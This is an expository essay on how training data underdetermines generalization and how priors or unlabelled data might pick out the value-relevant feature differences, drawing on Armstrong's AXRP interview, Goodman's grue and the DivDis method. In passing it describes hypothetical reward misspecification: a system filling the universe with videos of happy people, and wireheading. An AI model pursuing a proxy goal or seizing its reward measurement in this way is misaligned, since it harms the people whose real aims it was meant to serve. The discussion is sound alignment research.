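# Choosing which feature differences matter when training data fits many generalizations

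## One training set, many generalizations

A machine-learning system has to apply what it learned from examples to situations the examples did not cover. The examples alone never determine how, because any finite set of them fits a huge number of rules that agree on the examples and disagree elsewhere. Most of those disagreements are irrelevant to what people value, and picking out the few that matter is a practical form of the old problem of induction. It has become a topic in AI safety because the rule a system learns may be its goal.

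Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who then led the company Aligned AI, gave an example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. Each training image shows two handwritten digits, one above the other. Some images have a 0 above a 0 and are labeled "zero"; the rest have a 1 above a 1 and are labeled "one". If the system is then given an image of a 1 above a 0, the training set doesn't determine what the label should be.

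Armstrong pointed out that the label in these images could depend on hundreds of features. The upper left curve of a zero predicts the label perfectly well, and so does every other piece of either digit, so a classifier could use any of them. People see only two candidates, the top digit and the bottom digit, which Armstrong attributes to a human judgement about which features are important.

A feature is any property of an input or situation that a rule can depend on, such as the top digit or a single stroke. A hypothesis is a complete rule that fits the training data. For a classifier, it assigns a label to every possible image; for a system that pursues goals, it is a reward function, which gives every outcome a score. A divergence, or split, is a situation in which features that always occurred together in training no longer do, so that hypotheses disagree, as with the 1 above a 0. A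 divergence is value-relevant if people would care which way the system resolves it, which depends on the people and the purpose. If the top digit stands for a dose of medicine, they would care a lot. A prior is a ranking or weighting of hypotheses that does not come from the training data, such as a preference for simple rules.

### Counting the rules

Suppose there are n features, each present or absent, and every training example has all of them or none. The features can combine in 2^n ways. Training fixes the label for two of these combinations (all and none), and each of the other 2^n − 2 can have either label. So the number of rules that fit is 2^(2^n − 2).

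With two features, there are four rules. If "present" means the digit is a 1, the rules are to follow the top digit, to follow the bottom digit, to answer "one" only if both digits are 1, and to answer "one" if either digit is 1.

| Image | Top | Bottom | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 above 0 (in training) | zero | zero | zero | zero |
| 1 above 1 (in training) | one | one | one | one |
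| 1 above 0 | one | zero | zero | one |
| 0 above 1 | zero | one | zero | one |

A label for the 1 above a 0 would cut the four rules to two, and a label for the 0 above a 1 would then leave one, so two features are manageable. But each added feature squares the number of rules and then multiplies it by four. Three features allow 64 rules, four allow 16,384 and five allow about 1.07 billion. With a hundred strokes, the number of rules has about 4 × 10^29 digits. Since a label for one mixed combination only halves the number of rules, asking people about every combination becomes impractical after only a few features.

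Nobody would propose most of these rules. Of the 1.07 billion for five features, exactly five depend on a single feature. Nearly all the others are arbitrary lookup tables, which might output "one" when only the first and fourth features are present and "zero" when the second is added. The formula counts all the rules equally, but no actual learner treats them equally. It also assumes that every combination of features can occur, whereas the strokes of a handwritten 0 seldom appear separately. Armstrong drew the practical lesson that the new images a system receives, even without labels, show which features do occur separately.

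### Ties between real models

Fragments suffice in real image collections too. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, worked with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They kept 5% of the pixels in each photograph, chosen by repeatedly removing those that a trained network's confidence depended on least, and blanked out the rest. New networks that saw only these remnants in training classified the remnants of test photographs almost as accurately as ordinary networks classify whole ones, though people could make out nothing meaningful in them. (A network that had seen the whole photograph picked the pixels, so part of the signal may lie in the choice of pixels.)

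One network classified its own 5% remnants with 94.8% accuracy. A second network, with the same design and training data but a different random starting point, classified the same remnants with 25.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. The two networks had come to rely on different fragments. Carter and colleagues concluded that the task remains "highly underdetermined".

Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. A simulated epidemic shows how this happens. In the standard model of susceptible, infected and recovered people, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission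 rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 both grow by 0.2 per day, but the first has about 30% of the population infected at its peak and the second under 5%. In the paper's simulations, forecasts that fit the early data identically had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

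Neural networks behaved much the same way. The team trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A larger model, pretrained on 300 million images, was far more accurate on the pixelated photographs, but its copies still differed by about 0.1 points on the ordinary test, 0.8 on pixelated photographs and 1.9 on photographs with altered contrast. These models are old, but the ambiguity comes from the data and the test, which don't distinguish between the possible generalizations, and making a network bigger doesn't by itself determine which one it learns.

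The same study includes a case closer to a moral question than whether a photograph is pixelated. The team pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The resulting models all performed about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and human ratings. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated professions with women or men. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in those jobs in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. So the random seed strongly affected how much a model relied on gender, even though accuracy was about the same.

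D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such ties from failures in which the unwanted feature improves accuracy in training. A skin-cancer classifier that relies on surgeons' ink marks is an example of the latter, because the marks reflect the doctor's judgement and a rule that ignored them would do worse on the training data. When the rules tie, the intended rule is as accurate in training as the others, and the only difficulty is that nothing in the pipeline favours it.

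For many datasets, many different models have about the same minimum error. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film. As *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) explains, several observers in the film describe one event in ways that are each coherent but contradict one another. The Rashomon set of a problem contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's error. Finding every model in the set is computationally infeasible in general, so researchers usually work with a sample.

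Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces such ties to noise. When outcomes are partly random, as with criminal reoffending, no model predicts very accurately and many are about equally accurate. Rudin expects ties to be less common when the input determines the label, as in recognizing a chair in a photograph. That seems right about noise, but ties can also have other causes. The double-digit images contain no noise, and their rules tie because the two digits never vary separately.

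Rudin also sees an advantage in large Rashomon sets, since a large one probably includes a simple model that people can read. People can then choose a model on grounds other than accuracy, and avoiding discrimination may be a strong reason to do so. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), citing work by Dai and colleagues, notes that a model drawn at random from a Rashomon set can be significantly more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one in it.

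### When the rule is a goal

The digit images are ambiguous because the training set is narrow. Ambiguity can also arise because the world changes and features that used to occur together no longer do. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of death. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain once always occurred together, so people could define death by the heart, which was easy to check. Because of advances in medicine, a patient whose heart has stopped may now be up and about the next day, and a police AI with the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons.

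Armstrong calls this model splintering, which happens when the features or concepts behind a goal break down as the model of the world changes. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to situations where its old definition no longer settles how it applies. It is called value extrapolation when the concept is a goal or a value. Armstrong places all such cases on one continuum, from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to a change in fundamental physics. The old concept may have one clear successor, as energy did after relativity, or several. For example, "temperature" now means both a quantity in physics and the sensation of heat, and both meanings developed from the old remark that it feels hot today. Franklin and colleagues hold that every human concept outside mathematics is a collection of correlated features, in which case any of these concepts can splinter.

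In the standard example for an AI system's goals, developers train a system on videos of happy people, perhaps with videos of sad people as examples of low reward. Both "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" fit this training, because every happy video had a happy person behind it. But a powerful system could produce the videos without the people, and Armstrong describes a failure in which it fills the universe with such videos.

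This is worse than a mislabelled digit. A classifier faces a case where the generalizations disagree when somebody happens to show it a mixed image. A system that acts on a reward function looks for ways to score well, so if videos are easier to make than happy lives, pursuing the wrong goal leads it to create the very situations in which the two goals differ.

Armstrong concedes that the video hypothesis fits the data better, since the rewards really were attached to videos, but he hopes the intended hypothesis ranks close behind. For a system with a good model of the world, the idea that real humans exist and are sometimes happy is not complicated, and it explains the data far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter would. He said he strongly believed this but had not proven it.

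### Which disagreements deserve attention

To avoid the universe of videos, a system must have "make people happy" among its candidates and detect that it calls for different actions than "make videos of happy people." The system, or the people overseeing it, must also decide that this conflict deserves attention when countless others do not. Work on training diverse hypotheses mainly addresses how to generate candidates and detect conflicts between them. Neither is much use without a way to select which conflicts matter, because the counting formula guarantees far more of them than anyone could examine.

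Armstrong said in the interview that one of the bigger challenges is to have the right extrapolation among the candidates, and complained that people take his work to be about choosing between them. If an AI's candidate goals are happy humans and videos of happy humans, he said, most of the problem is already solved. People can tell it which they meant, or it can pursue a cautious mixture, for instance by maximizing the sum of the logarithms of the two rewards. That sum falls without limit as either reward approaches zero, so a world with many videos but no happy people would score very badly.

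Filan answered that even then the crazy extrapolations have to be ruled out first, and Armstrong agreed that a choice between just two generalizations was a simplification. It is a large simplification, because narrowing the options to two means ruling out every other rule that fits the training data, which already requires some way of telling which differences matter.

Filan's example of a difference that does not matter is the length of the Bitcoin blockchain, the digital currency's ledger, which reaches a new record almost every day. Suppose a person wants a high bank balance. One hypothesis is that they always want it high, and another is that they want it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, and low after that. Everything the person has done so far fits both hypotheses. One can construct a similar alternative for any value and any quantity that keeps growing, so differences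 of this sort arise all the time.

Armstrong accepted that the space of possible extrapolations is huge and growing, but said that the space of useful and acceptable ones is not. He compared the problem to describing the atoms in a room, which also have too many combinations to count, but which physicists handle with simplifications and statistics.

In the blockchain case, the account holder would be furious if the system acted on the reversed hypothesis, so the disagreement technically meets the definition of value-relevant. It still isn't worth anyone's attention, because the answer is obvious. A disagreement can be safe to skip either because any resolution is acceptable or because only one hypothesis is plausible. If a system treated an obvious case as one where any resolution is acceptable, and chose at random, it would do real damage.

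The cautious mixture does not help here either. Filan observed that a value and its exact reversal average out to zero, which would leave the system with no preferences. Armstrong agreed that the mixture fails for strictly opposed values, but he replied that one should ignore sudden reversals unless people's behaviour hints at them, just as scientists do not expect a law of nature to flip tomorrow for no reason. Filan kept asking how a program could come to ignore such reversals without someone programming it to. Armstrong said the difficulty was exactly analogous to the problem of induction, and Filan suggested that the system would then need some kind of prior over concepts.

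## Why a prior is needed, and which priors about concepts have been proposed

A prior over concepts would rank some differences between situations above others. Treating each new case like the training examples it most resembles cannot provide this ranking by itself, because resemblance depends on which properties one counts. If one counts them all, any two things resemble each other to the same degree.

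### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969 and named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's "The Ugly Duckling", because it implies that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* works through a version with infinitely many predicates, but the finite version can be proved in a few lines.

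Given N distinct objects, a predicate is either true or false of each one. If predicates that are true of exactly the same objects count as one, there are 2^N predicates. Among the predicates that are true of two particular objects, only the values for the other N − 2 objects can vary. Every pair of objects therefore shares the same number of predicates, 2^(N−2).

The four double-digit images give N = 4, so there are 16 predicates and every pair of images shares four.

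| Pair of images | The four predicates they share |
|---|---|
| 1 above 0, 1 above 1 | top digit is 1; contains a 1; is not 0 above 1; is one of the four images |
| 1 above 0, 0 above 0 | bottom digit is 0; contains a 0; is not 0 above 1; is one of the four images |
| 0 above 0, 1 above 1 | digits match; is not 1 above 0; is not 0 above 1; is one of the four images |

So the 1 above a 0 is exactly as similar to the "one" training image as to the "zero" training image, and the two training images are just as similar to each other, despite their opposite labels. The theorem is closely related to the earlier count of rules. The four rules that fit the training set are the four predicates that are true of the 1 above a 1 and false of the 0 above a 0. With n features there are N = 2^n possible images, and substituting this into 2^(N−2) gives the formula for the number of fitting rules.

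Blumson concludes that it is better to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are than to exclude ones like "is not 0 above 1" for not being real properties. Blumson tests several ways of cutting the list down, and two of them again make all pairs equally similar. If one keeps only predicates that are true of something, any two objects still share a third of the properties that either has. If one keeps only the most specific predicates, each of which describes a single kind of thing completely, no two different objects share anything.

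Logic puts some limits on the weights. In Blumson's scheme, "red and square" weighs at least as much as "red", and "red or square" weighs no more than "red". The scheme also allows "red or orange" to weigh more than "yellow or purple" even if all four colours weigh the same. But these limits don't favour the top digit over the bottom one, and the actual weights have to come from outside logic.

### Grue

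The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a similar problem in predictions over time. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman supposes that all emeralds examined before some time t have been green. He then defines a thing as "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis predicts that emeralds first examined after t will be blue. One can define similar predicates to support any prediction. For example, if "emerose" applies to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later, all emeroses examined so far are grue, which supports the prediction that roses examined later will be blue.

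Goodman argued that grue can't be rejected because its definition mentions a date, which is most people's first objection to it. He defined a partner, "bleen", which means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would define green as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", and would object that the definition of green mentions a date. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no test of logical form can separate the good predicates from the bad. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a general theorem that covers both grue and the ugly duckling.

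Goodman's own solution was to compare how people had used the words in the past. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better entrenched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, his rule applies when two conflicting hypotheses both have supporting cases, no counterexamples and some cases still to check. The hypothesis with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. If neither predicate is better entrenched, the rule selects neither hypothesis.

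Entrenchment is a workable prior, and it rules out date-dependent values such as the one in Filan's blockchain example. It doesn't help choose between "happy people" and "videos of happy people", since both are ordinary phrases with long records of use. It also helps little with new concepts, because when a technology creates a distinction that nobody has drawn before, no word for it has a record of use. Finally, the rule describes which predicates people have relied on but doesn't explain why those predicates should fit the world.

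### Preferences and irrationality

An AI that learns what people want from what they do faces a further ambiguity, even if it can predict their behaviour perfectly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as two parts. The reward function R gives the value the person places on each action in each state. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π.

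Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Suppose someone eats an apple every day. Perhaps they like apples and do what they like. Perhaps they hate apples and always do what they like least. Or perhaps they have no preferences at all and simply eat apples. The paper has a formal version of each explanation:

- a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else
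- the reverse planner, which takes the action with the lowest reward, paired with the negative of that reward
- a planner that produces the person's behaviour whatever the reward is, paired with a reward of zero everywhere.

Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, does little to rule out these silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Given the simplest pair of planner and reward compatible with the behaviour, a short program can run the planner on the reward to get the behaviour, and another short program can build any of the three silly explanations from that behaviour. Each silly explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation.

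The true explanation probably isn't that simple, because it has to specify people's biases exactly. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the true planner would have to account for why the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which the paper supports with evidence that human judgements of rationality are complicated and variable.

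The result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats each reward function as its negative. Changing two signs takes almost no extra code, so the two pairs are about equally simple. A simplicity prior therefore gives them about the same probability, even though one describes a person pursuing what they want and the other a person systematically avoiding it. The potential loss is large, because whatever policy an AI follows, some reward function compatible with the behaviour makes that policy's shortfall at least half the largest possible.

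Inferring rewards still requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply them. Many learning systems assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often and make mistakes at random. This assumption excludes the person who hates apples, but it is false because people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that some weaker assumption would be enough. People routinely judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

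### Simplicity

Although simplicity cannot do the whole job, it does a great deal of it. With five features, an arbitrary rule that fits the training set has a free choice for each of 30 mixed combinations, so it takes 30 bits to write down. Naming one of the five features takes less than three. A prior that halves the weight of a rule for each extra bit gives almost any particular lookup table a negligible share. (Neural networks have a built-in bias of their own, and it need not match this measure.)

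However, the measure depends on the choice of programming language. Complexity in one language differs from complexity in another by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Changing the language can therefore reverse which of "green" and "grue" is simpler. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic terms, "green" is the longer program. Armstrong and Mindermann also had to restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, because one could always invent a language in which the true explanation of a person has the code "0".

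Even in a reasonable language, a simplicity prior ranks rules by length, which has no particular connection to what people value. "Follow the top digit" and "follow the bottom digit" are equally short, but the choice between them could determine a dose of medicine. People's values may also take a long rule to describe. Armstrong said in the AXRP interview that these values are clearly not pieces of one well-defined utility function, and are as complex as the evaluations all human brains would make across every situation they could realistically encounter.

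### Natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language people speak. On his view, mass and charge are perfectly natural, and physics tries to list such properties. Others are natural to a lesser degree. According to Blumson, Lewis took the weight of a property to be objective, while Goodman thought it depended on how important the property is to people.

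Lewis's proposal gives a reason to prefer green to grue, provided that green is more natural. But it offers little guidance about everyday things. Blumson notes that ordinary objects do not usually resemble each other in their fundamental physical properties, so the proposal needs an account of the natural properties of larger things, and philosophers disagree sharply about what that account should be.

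The most natural differences are also not always the ones people care about. A diamond of carbon-13 differs from one of carbon-12 in a way that matters in physics, but few people buying a ring would care. Many of them do care whether a diamond came from a mine or a laboratory, though the two stones may be almost identical physically. An AI that ranked differences by naturalness would put the isotope above the diamond's origin, which is the wrong order for these buyers. Armstrong's example of clickbait shows why such mismatches are common. To count as clickbait, something must attract people's attention, which is a fact about behaviour, and this must be bad for them, which is a value judgement. A list of natural properties would include the second condition only if it included some values.

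### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to explain mathematically which concepts are natural, without appealing to fundamental physics. *Natural Abstraction*, a page on the forum LessWrong, divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into two claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away can be summarized much more briefly than the full system, and that these summaries are the concepts people typically use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries.

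If this is right, it would matter for AI because two systems can agree on every prediction while having very different concepts. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice and Bob make the same predictions about a series of numbers, but Alice thinks of them as rolls of one biased die, while Bob uses a large neural network. People who care about the bias of the die need to know whether anything inside Bob's network corresponds to it. The bias is a latent variable, which is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly.

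The essay *Natural Latents* describes the kind of concept that should carry over. In its example, Alice draws random green and purple lines. She copies the picture, erases the purple lines from the copy, and sends it to Bob, who adds purple lines of his own. Carol has seen Alice's picture and wants to predict Bob's. The green lines are a natural latent because once Carol knows them, nothing else in Alice's picture helps her predict Bob's, and because she can read them off either picture alone.

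The same idea partly explains why people see two features in a double-digit image rather than hundreds. Any large piece of the top digit shows which digit it is, and once the digit is known, seeing one piece helps much less in predicting the others. The digit is therefore a fairly good natural latent for its strokes. In the training set alone, however, the two digits always match, so a single latent is enough for both.

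In *Natural Latents*, a formal paper with the same main title as the essay, Wentworth and Lorell assume that agents can agree on how to divide what they observe into separate parts, and they say this assumption is crucial. They usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, which is reasonable for physical objects. But this still assumes that some divisions count and others don't, so Goodman's problem can arise again in choosing them. If an AI divided its observations very differently from people, the theory would not guarantee that it had the same concepts.

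In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, their research plan, Wentworth and Lorell say that they spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on natural latents. They get feedback by checking how the mathematics applies to many ordinary physical systems, and they expect human understanding to remain the main bottleneck even if AI systems take over some of the work. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

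If the hypothesis is true, an AI would have people's concept of a happy person, which would help greatly in choosing the right generalization among the candidates. But it would also have the concept of a video. The length of the Bitcoin blockchain is close to an ideal natural latent, since thousands of computers hold copies of the ledger and anyone can read the length from any of them. A prior that favours natural abstractions would therefore rank Filan's irrelevant feature very highly. Natural abstractions may be a good guide to what people can have values about, but they don't determine which of those things people do value.

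### Invariance across environments

A different approach is to prefer features that predict the label equally well in every environment. A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows should be less accurate on photographs taken on beaches, whereas the shape of a cow should predict "cow" in both pastures and beaches. A learner with data from several environments can therefore exclude accidental features whose relation to the label varies between them, however simple those features are.

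The method requires knowing which environment each example came from. Without that information, the same data can support opposite conclusions. Suppose 200 double-digit images come from two sources, with some label errors and equal numbers of the two labels throughout. This table shows how often each digit agrees with the label.

| Source | Both digits agree | Only the top agrees | Only the bottom agrees | Neither agrees |
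|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 images | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Second 100 images | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| All 200 images | 128 | 32 | 32 | 8 |

The top digit agrees with the label in 80% of the images from each source. The bottom digit agrees in 90% from the first source and 70% from the second, so the top digit is the invariant feature. Across all 200 images, however, each digit agrees with the label 80% of the time, and the same images could be sorted into two different groups. In one group, both digits would agree with the label in 72 images, only the top digit in 18, only the bottom digit in 8, and neither in 2. In the other, the corresponding counts would be 56, 14, 24 and 6. The bottom digit would then be the invariant feature, agreeing with the label in 80% of each group. No procedure can therefore determine from the pooled images alone which digit is invariant. It would also need the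 source of each image or a further assumption about the sources.

Knowing the environments is not always enough either, because they have to differ in how the features relate to the label. In Armstrong's original training set, both digits match the label in every image, so both are invariant however one divides the images into environments. Similarly, a stopped heart was a reliable sign of death in every environment until medicine changed.

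A stable feature is also not necessarily one we value. In the example of the happy videos, the reward was attached to the video whatever country or year the footage came from, so "make videos of happy people" is at least as invariant as "make people happy". Testing for invariance is a good way to detect features that predict well by accident in one place, but it is poor at detecting a proxy that works everywhere in training.

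### Structure within human values

The four priors above rank features without using anyone's values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) starts from some values that the AI already knows and predicts others from them. For example, de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, despite never having met the cousin or seen how they behave around scorpions. The prediction is based on other things the cousin very probably values, such as health.

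Much of what people want is a means to something else. Miriam values being vaccinated because she believes it makes flu less likely. In the paper's formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of some other outcome x, according to the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. The expected loss falls from 10 to 4, so vaccination is worth 6 to her, even if she has never thought about it. If she believed herself immune already, it would be worth nothing.

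Standard methods for learning rewards from behaviour leave this structure out. A system that watches Miriam get her shot may conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would then learn nothing about her attitude to flu and would have no reason to expect her to refuse a vaccine that did not work. De Font-Reaulx argues that a system with the structure could also predict people's attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened, because these would damage so much else that people value.

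This prior addresses relevance directly. A difference matters to a person to the extent that it affects something they care about, and most differences don't. The prior therefore rules out far more than simplicity does, and for a better reason. But the paper gives only worked examples and reports no test of a system built on the prior. The values at the bottom of the hierarchy, r(o), must also come from some other source. Inferring them from behaviour requires assuming that people act sensibly on their beliefs, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour cannot confirm this assumption. For example, Miriam would get the same flu shot whether she wanted to avoid flu and acted sensibly or wanted flu and always acted against her own wishes.

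Another difficulty is that someone may value smoking only because they wrongly think it harmless. The formula gives the value they actually place on it. De Font-Reaulx leaves open the ethical question of whether an AI should go by that value or by what the person would want if they knew the facts.

### The blockchain and consciousness

Filan's blockchain example, from the AXRP interview, tests all of these priors, especially when combined with a second example. A longer blockchain is irrelevant to what people value, but switching off everyone's consciousness would matter enormously. Both situations are outside the system's experience. The system should carry on as before in the first but not in the second, because smiling bodies with nobody conscious inside them are not what people meant by happiness. Filan asked whether this amounted to an impossibility result.

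Armstrong replied that human judgement is very clear about which of the two changes is relevant, and acknowledged that "we're using our human judgment for that." He added that people do not care about blockchains for their own sake, so the system does not need to extrapolate that concept. Filan pointed out that the system still has to decide what to do about the bank balance when the blockchain gets longer. Armstrong thought this was mostly an empirical question, because a system that works out why the person wants money can find out whether the blockchain is relevant to that reason. This is very close to de Font-Reaulx's approach, and it works well here because one more block does not affect anything the person wants the money for.

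Filan was not satisfied, because the deeper values might themselves change with the blockchain. Armstrong gave three grounds for dismissing such a flip.

One proposed prior penalizes complexity. A value that reverses at a particular block needs an extra clause naming that block. Picking out one block among the first million takes about 20 bits, so a prior that halves the weight for each bit makes a reversal at that block roughly a million times less likely than no reversal. A round block number would take fewer bits. But the same penalty applies to "happiness counts only if someone is conscious", which adds a clause to "happiness counts". If the system has learned happiness from smiles and laughter, the penalty favors continuing to value them after consciousness is gone. Armstrong said he did not want to rely too much on complexity.

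He put more weight on the fact that no other human values behave like this. People's preferences about food, friends and freedom have not reversed at any length of the blockchain so far, so it would be surprising if their preferences about money did. This is sensible, but Goodman had considered this form of reasoning. Finding that iron conducts electricity throughout makes it more credible that zirconium does too, but it isn't evidence about whether all the objects on a desk conduct. Evidence about one case supports a conclusion about another only if both belong to the right sort of class, and the original problem was to decide which classes those are. The evidence about human values also comes only from a world with consciousness, so the lack of past reversals doesn't help predict whether those values would reverse in a world without it.

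Armstrong's remaining ground was people's preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences. People would tend to say no if asked whether they want their values to reverse when the blockchain reaches a new length, and they would presumably say that happiness without consciousness is worth little or nothing. Of the three grounds, only this one correctly treats consciousness as important and blockchain length as unimportant, because it uses people's views about what matters.

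That leaves Filan's question of how a programmer would write this down. The system can observe the whole world, so nobody can simply hide the blockchain from it. Armstrong suggested penalizing each candidate extrapolation for complexity, for reversing at random and for conflicting with people's estimated meta-preferences, then choosing the one with the lowest total penalty. When Filan asked how to define "reversing at random" in a program, Armstrong turned to averaging over many extrapolations, which brought back the problem of a value and its opposite cancelling out.

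The difficulty is deciding which reversals are "random". Armstrong's rule is to ignore a reversal unless there is some sign of it in people's behaviour. This gives the right answer for the blockchain but the wrong one for consciousness, because people have never had occasion to behave differently towards a world of unconscious smiling bodies. To get both right, the programmer has to specify which features are good reasons for a value to change, and a list of those features is the prior that the rule was supposed to replace.

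Armstrong does not object to putting some of it in by hand. Programmers already do this, often without noticing. If a filter treats list articles as likely clickbait, someone has built in a judgement about what is good for readers. He also hoped to find a formula that would define wireheading, in which a system takes control of how its reward is measured instead of achieving what the reward was meant to measure. He gave 40% odds that a sufficiently clear formula exists. If he found one, he would add it to the definition of value extrapolation. He would also add a rule against random reversals if it worked in tests.

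Meta-preferences are more general than a hand-written list, but they are less reliable than they look in the blockchain example, where nearly everyone would give the same answer about a flip at a new block. On harder questions, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values vary with details as trivial as question order, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. What people say about their values is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. Armstrong conceded to Filan that such statements are evidence only given some assumption about how they relate to what people value.

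## Using unlabelled data to find features that come apart

A prior ranks features before a system encounters new situations. The alternative is to wait for those situations and see which features that occurred together in training now occur separately. The new data is usually unlabelled, but it still shows which combinations of features occur. If two rules give the same answer in every situation that comes up, there is no need to choose between them.

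The features worth considering therefore depend on the new images. Armstrong noted in the AXRP interview that if the new images join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, the relevant features become the halves instead of the top and bottom digits, even though the labelled images are the same.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, made this precise by treating two hypotheses as equivalent if they agree on every example in the unlabelled set. If only two of the 30 mixed combinations of five features appear in that set, the 1.07 billion rules that fit the training data form just four groups, and two labels, one for each combination, are enough to identify the right group. If k mixed combinations appear, the rules form 2^k groups, however many features there are.

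The other 28 combinations stay ambiguous, which is harmless as long as they never occur. Lee and colleagues remark that the unlabelled set can also be read as specifying which kinds of variation matter most. The method depends on this assumption, which is reasonable when researchers collect the set where they will use the system.

In practice the images don't come sorted by combination, so a learner has to find the groups itself from the pixels. Two teams published methods for this in February 2022. Both use diversification, which means training several hypotheses to fit the labelled data but make different predictions on the unlabelled data.

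### DivDis

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis. It uses one neural network with several heads. The body of the network, which all the heads share, turns an image into a list of numbers, and each head is a final layer that turns those numbers into its own answer. Ordinary training would give every head much the same rule, usually the one that is easiest to learn. DivDis instead minimizes

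Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two terms.

- L_xent is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) on the labelled data. It is high when a head gives the correct label a low probability, so it keeps every head consistent with the training set.
- L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. It is the divergence between the joint distribution p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) and the product p(ŷᵢ)p(ŷⱼ), and it is zero when the answers are statistically independent.
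- L_reg compares the proportions of labels that a head gives on the unlabelled data with the proportions the researchers expect, often those of the training set. Without it, a head could give every unlabelled image the same answer, since a constant answer is independent of everything.

Lee and colleagues penalize mutual information between the heads' predictions instead of rewarding disagreement. If disagreement were rewarded, a head could copy another head's rule and output the opposite answer on every unlabelled image. The two would disagree completely while relying on the same features. Mutual information is equally high for a perfect copy and a perfect opposite, so the penalty discourages both.

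After training, people have to choose a head. DivDis sorts the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, people label the few at the top of the list, and the head with the most correct answers wins. People can also label images picked at random, which lets them do the labelling in advance but wastes effort on images where the heads agree. A bound in the paper gives the number of random labels that is enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ:

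m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²,

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. For two heads, a 5% chance of failure and Δ = 0.5, this comes to 36 labels. In one of the experiments random labelling worked with 32, while a single label was enough when DivDis picked the image.

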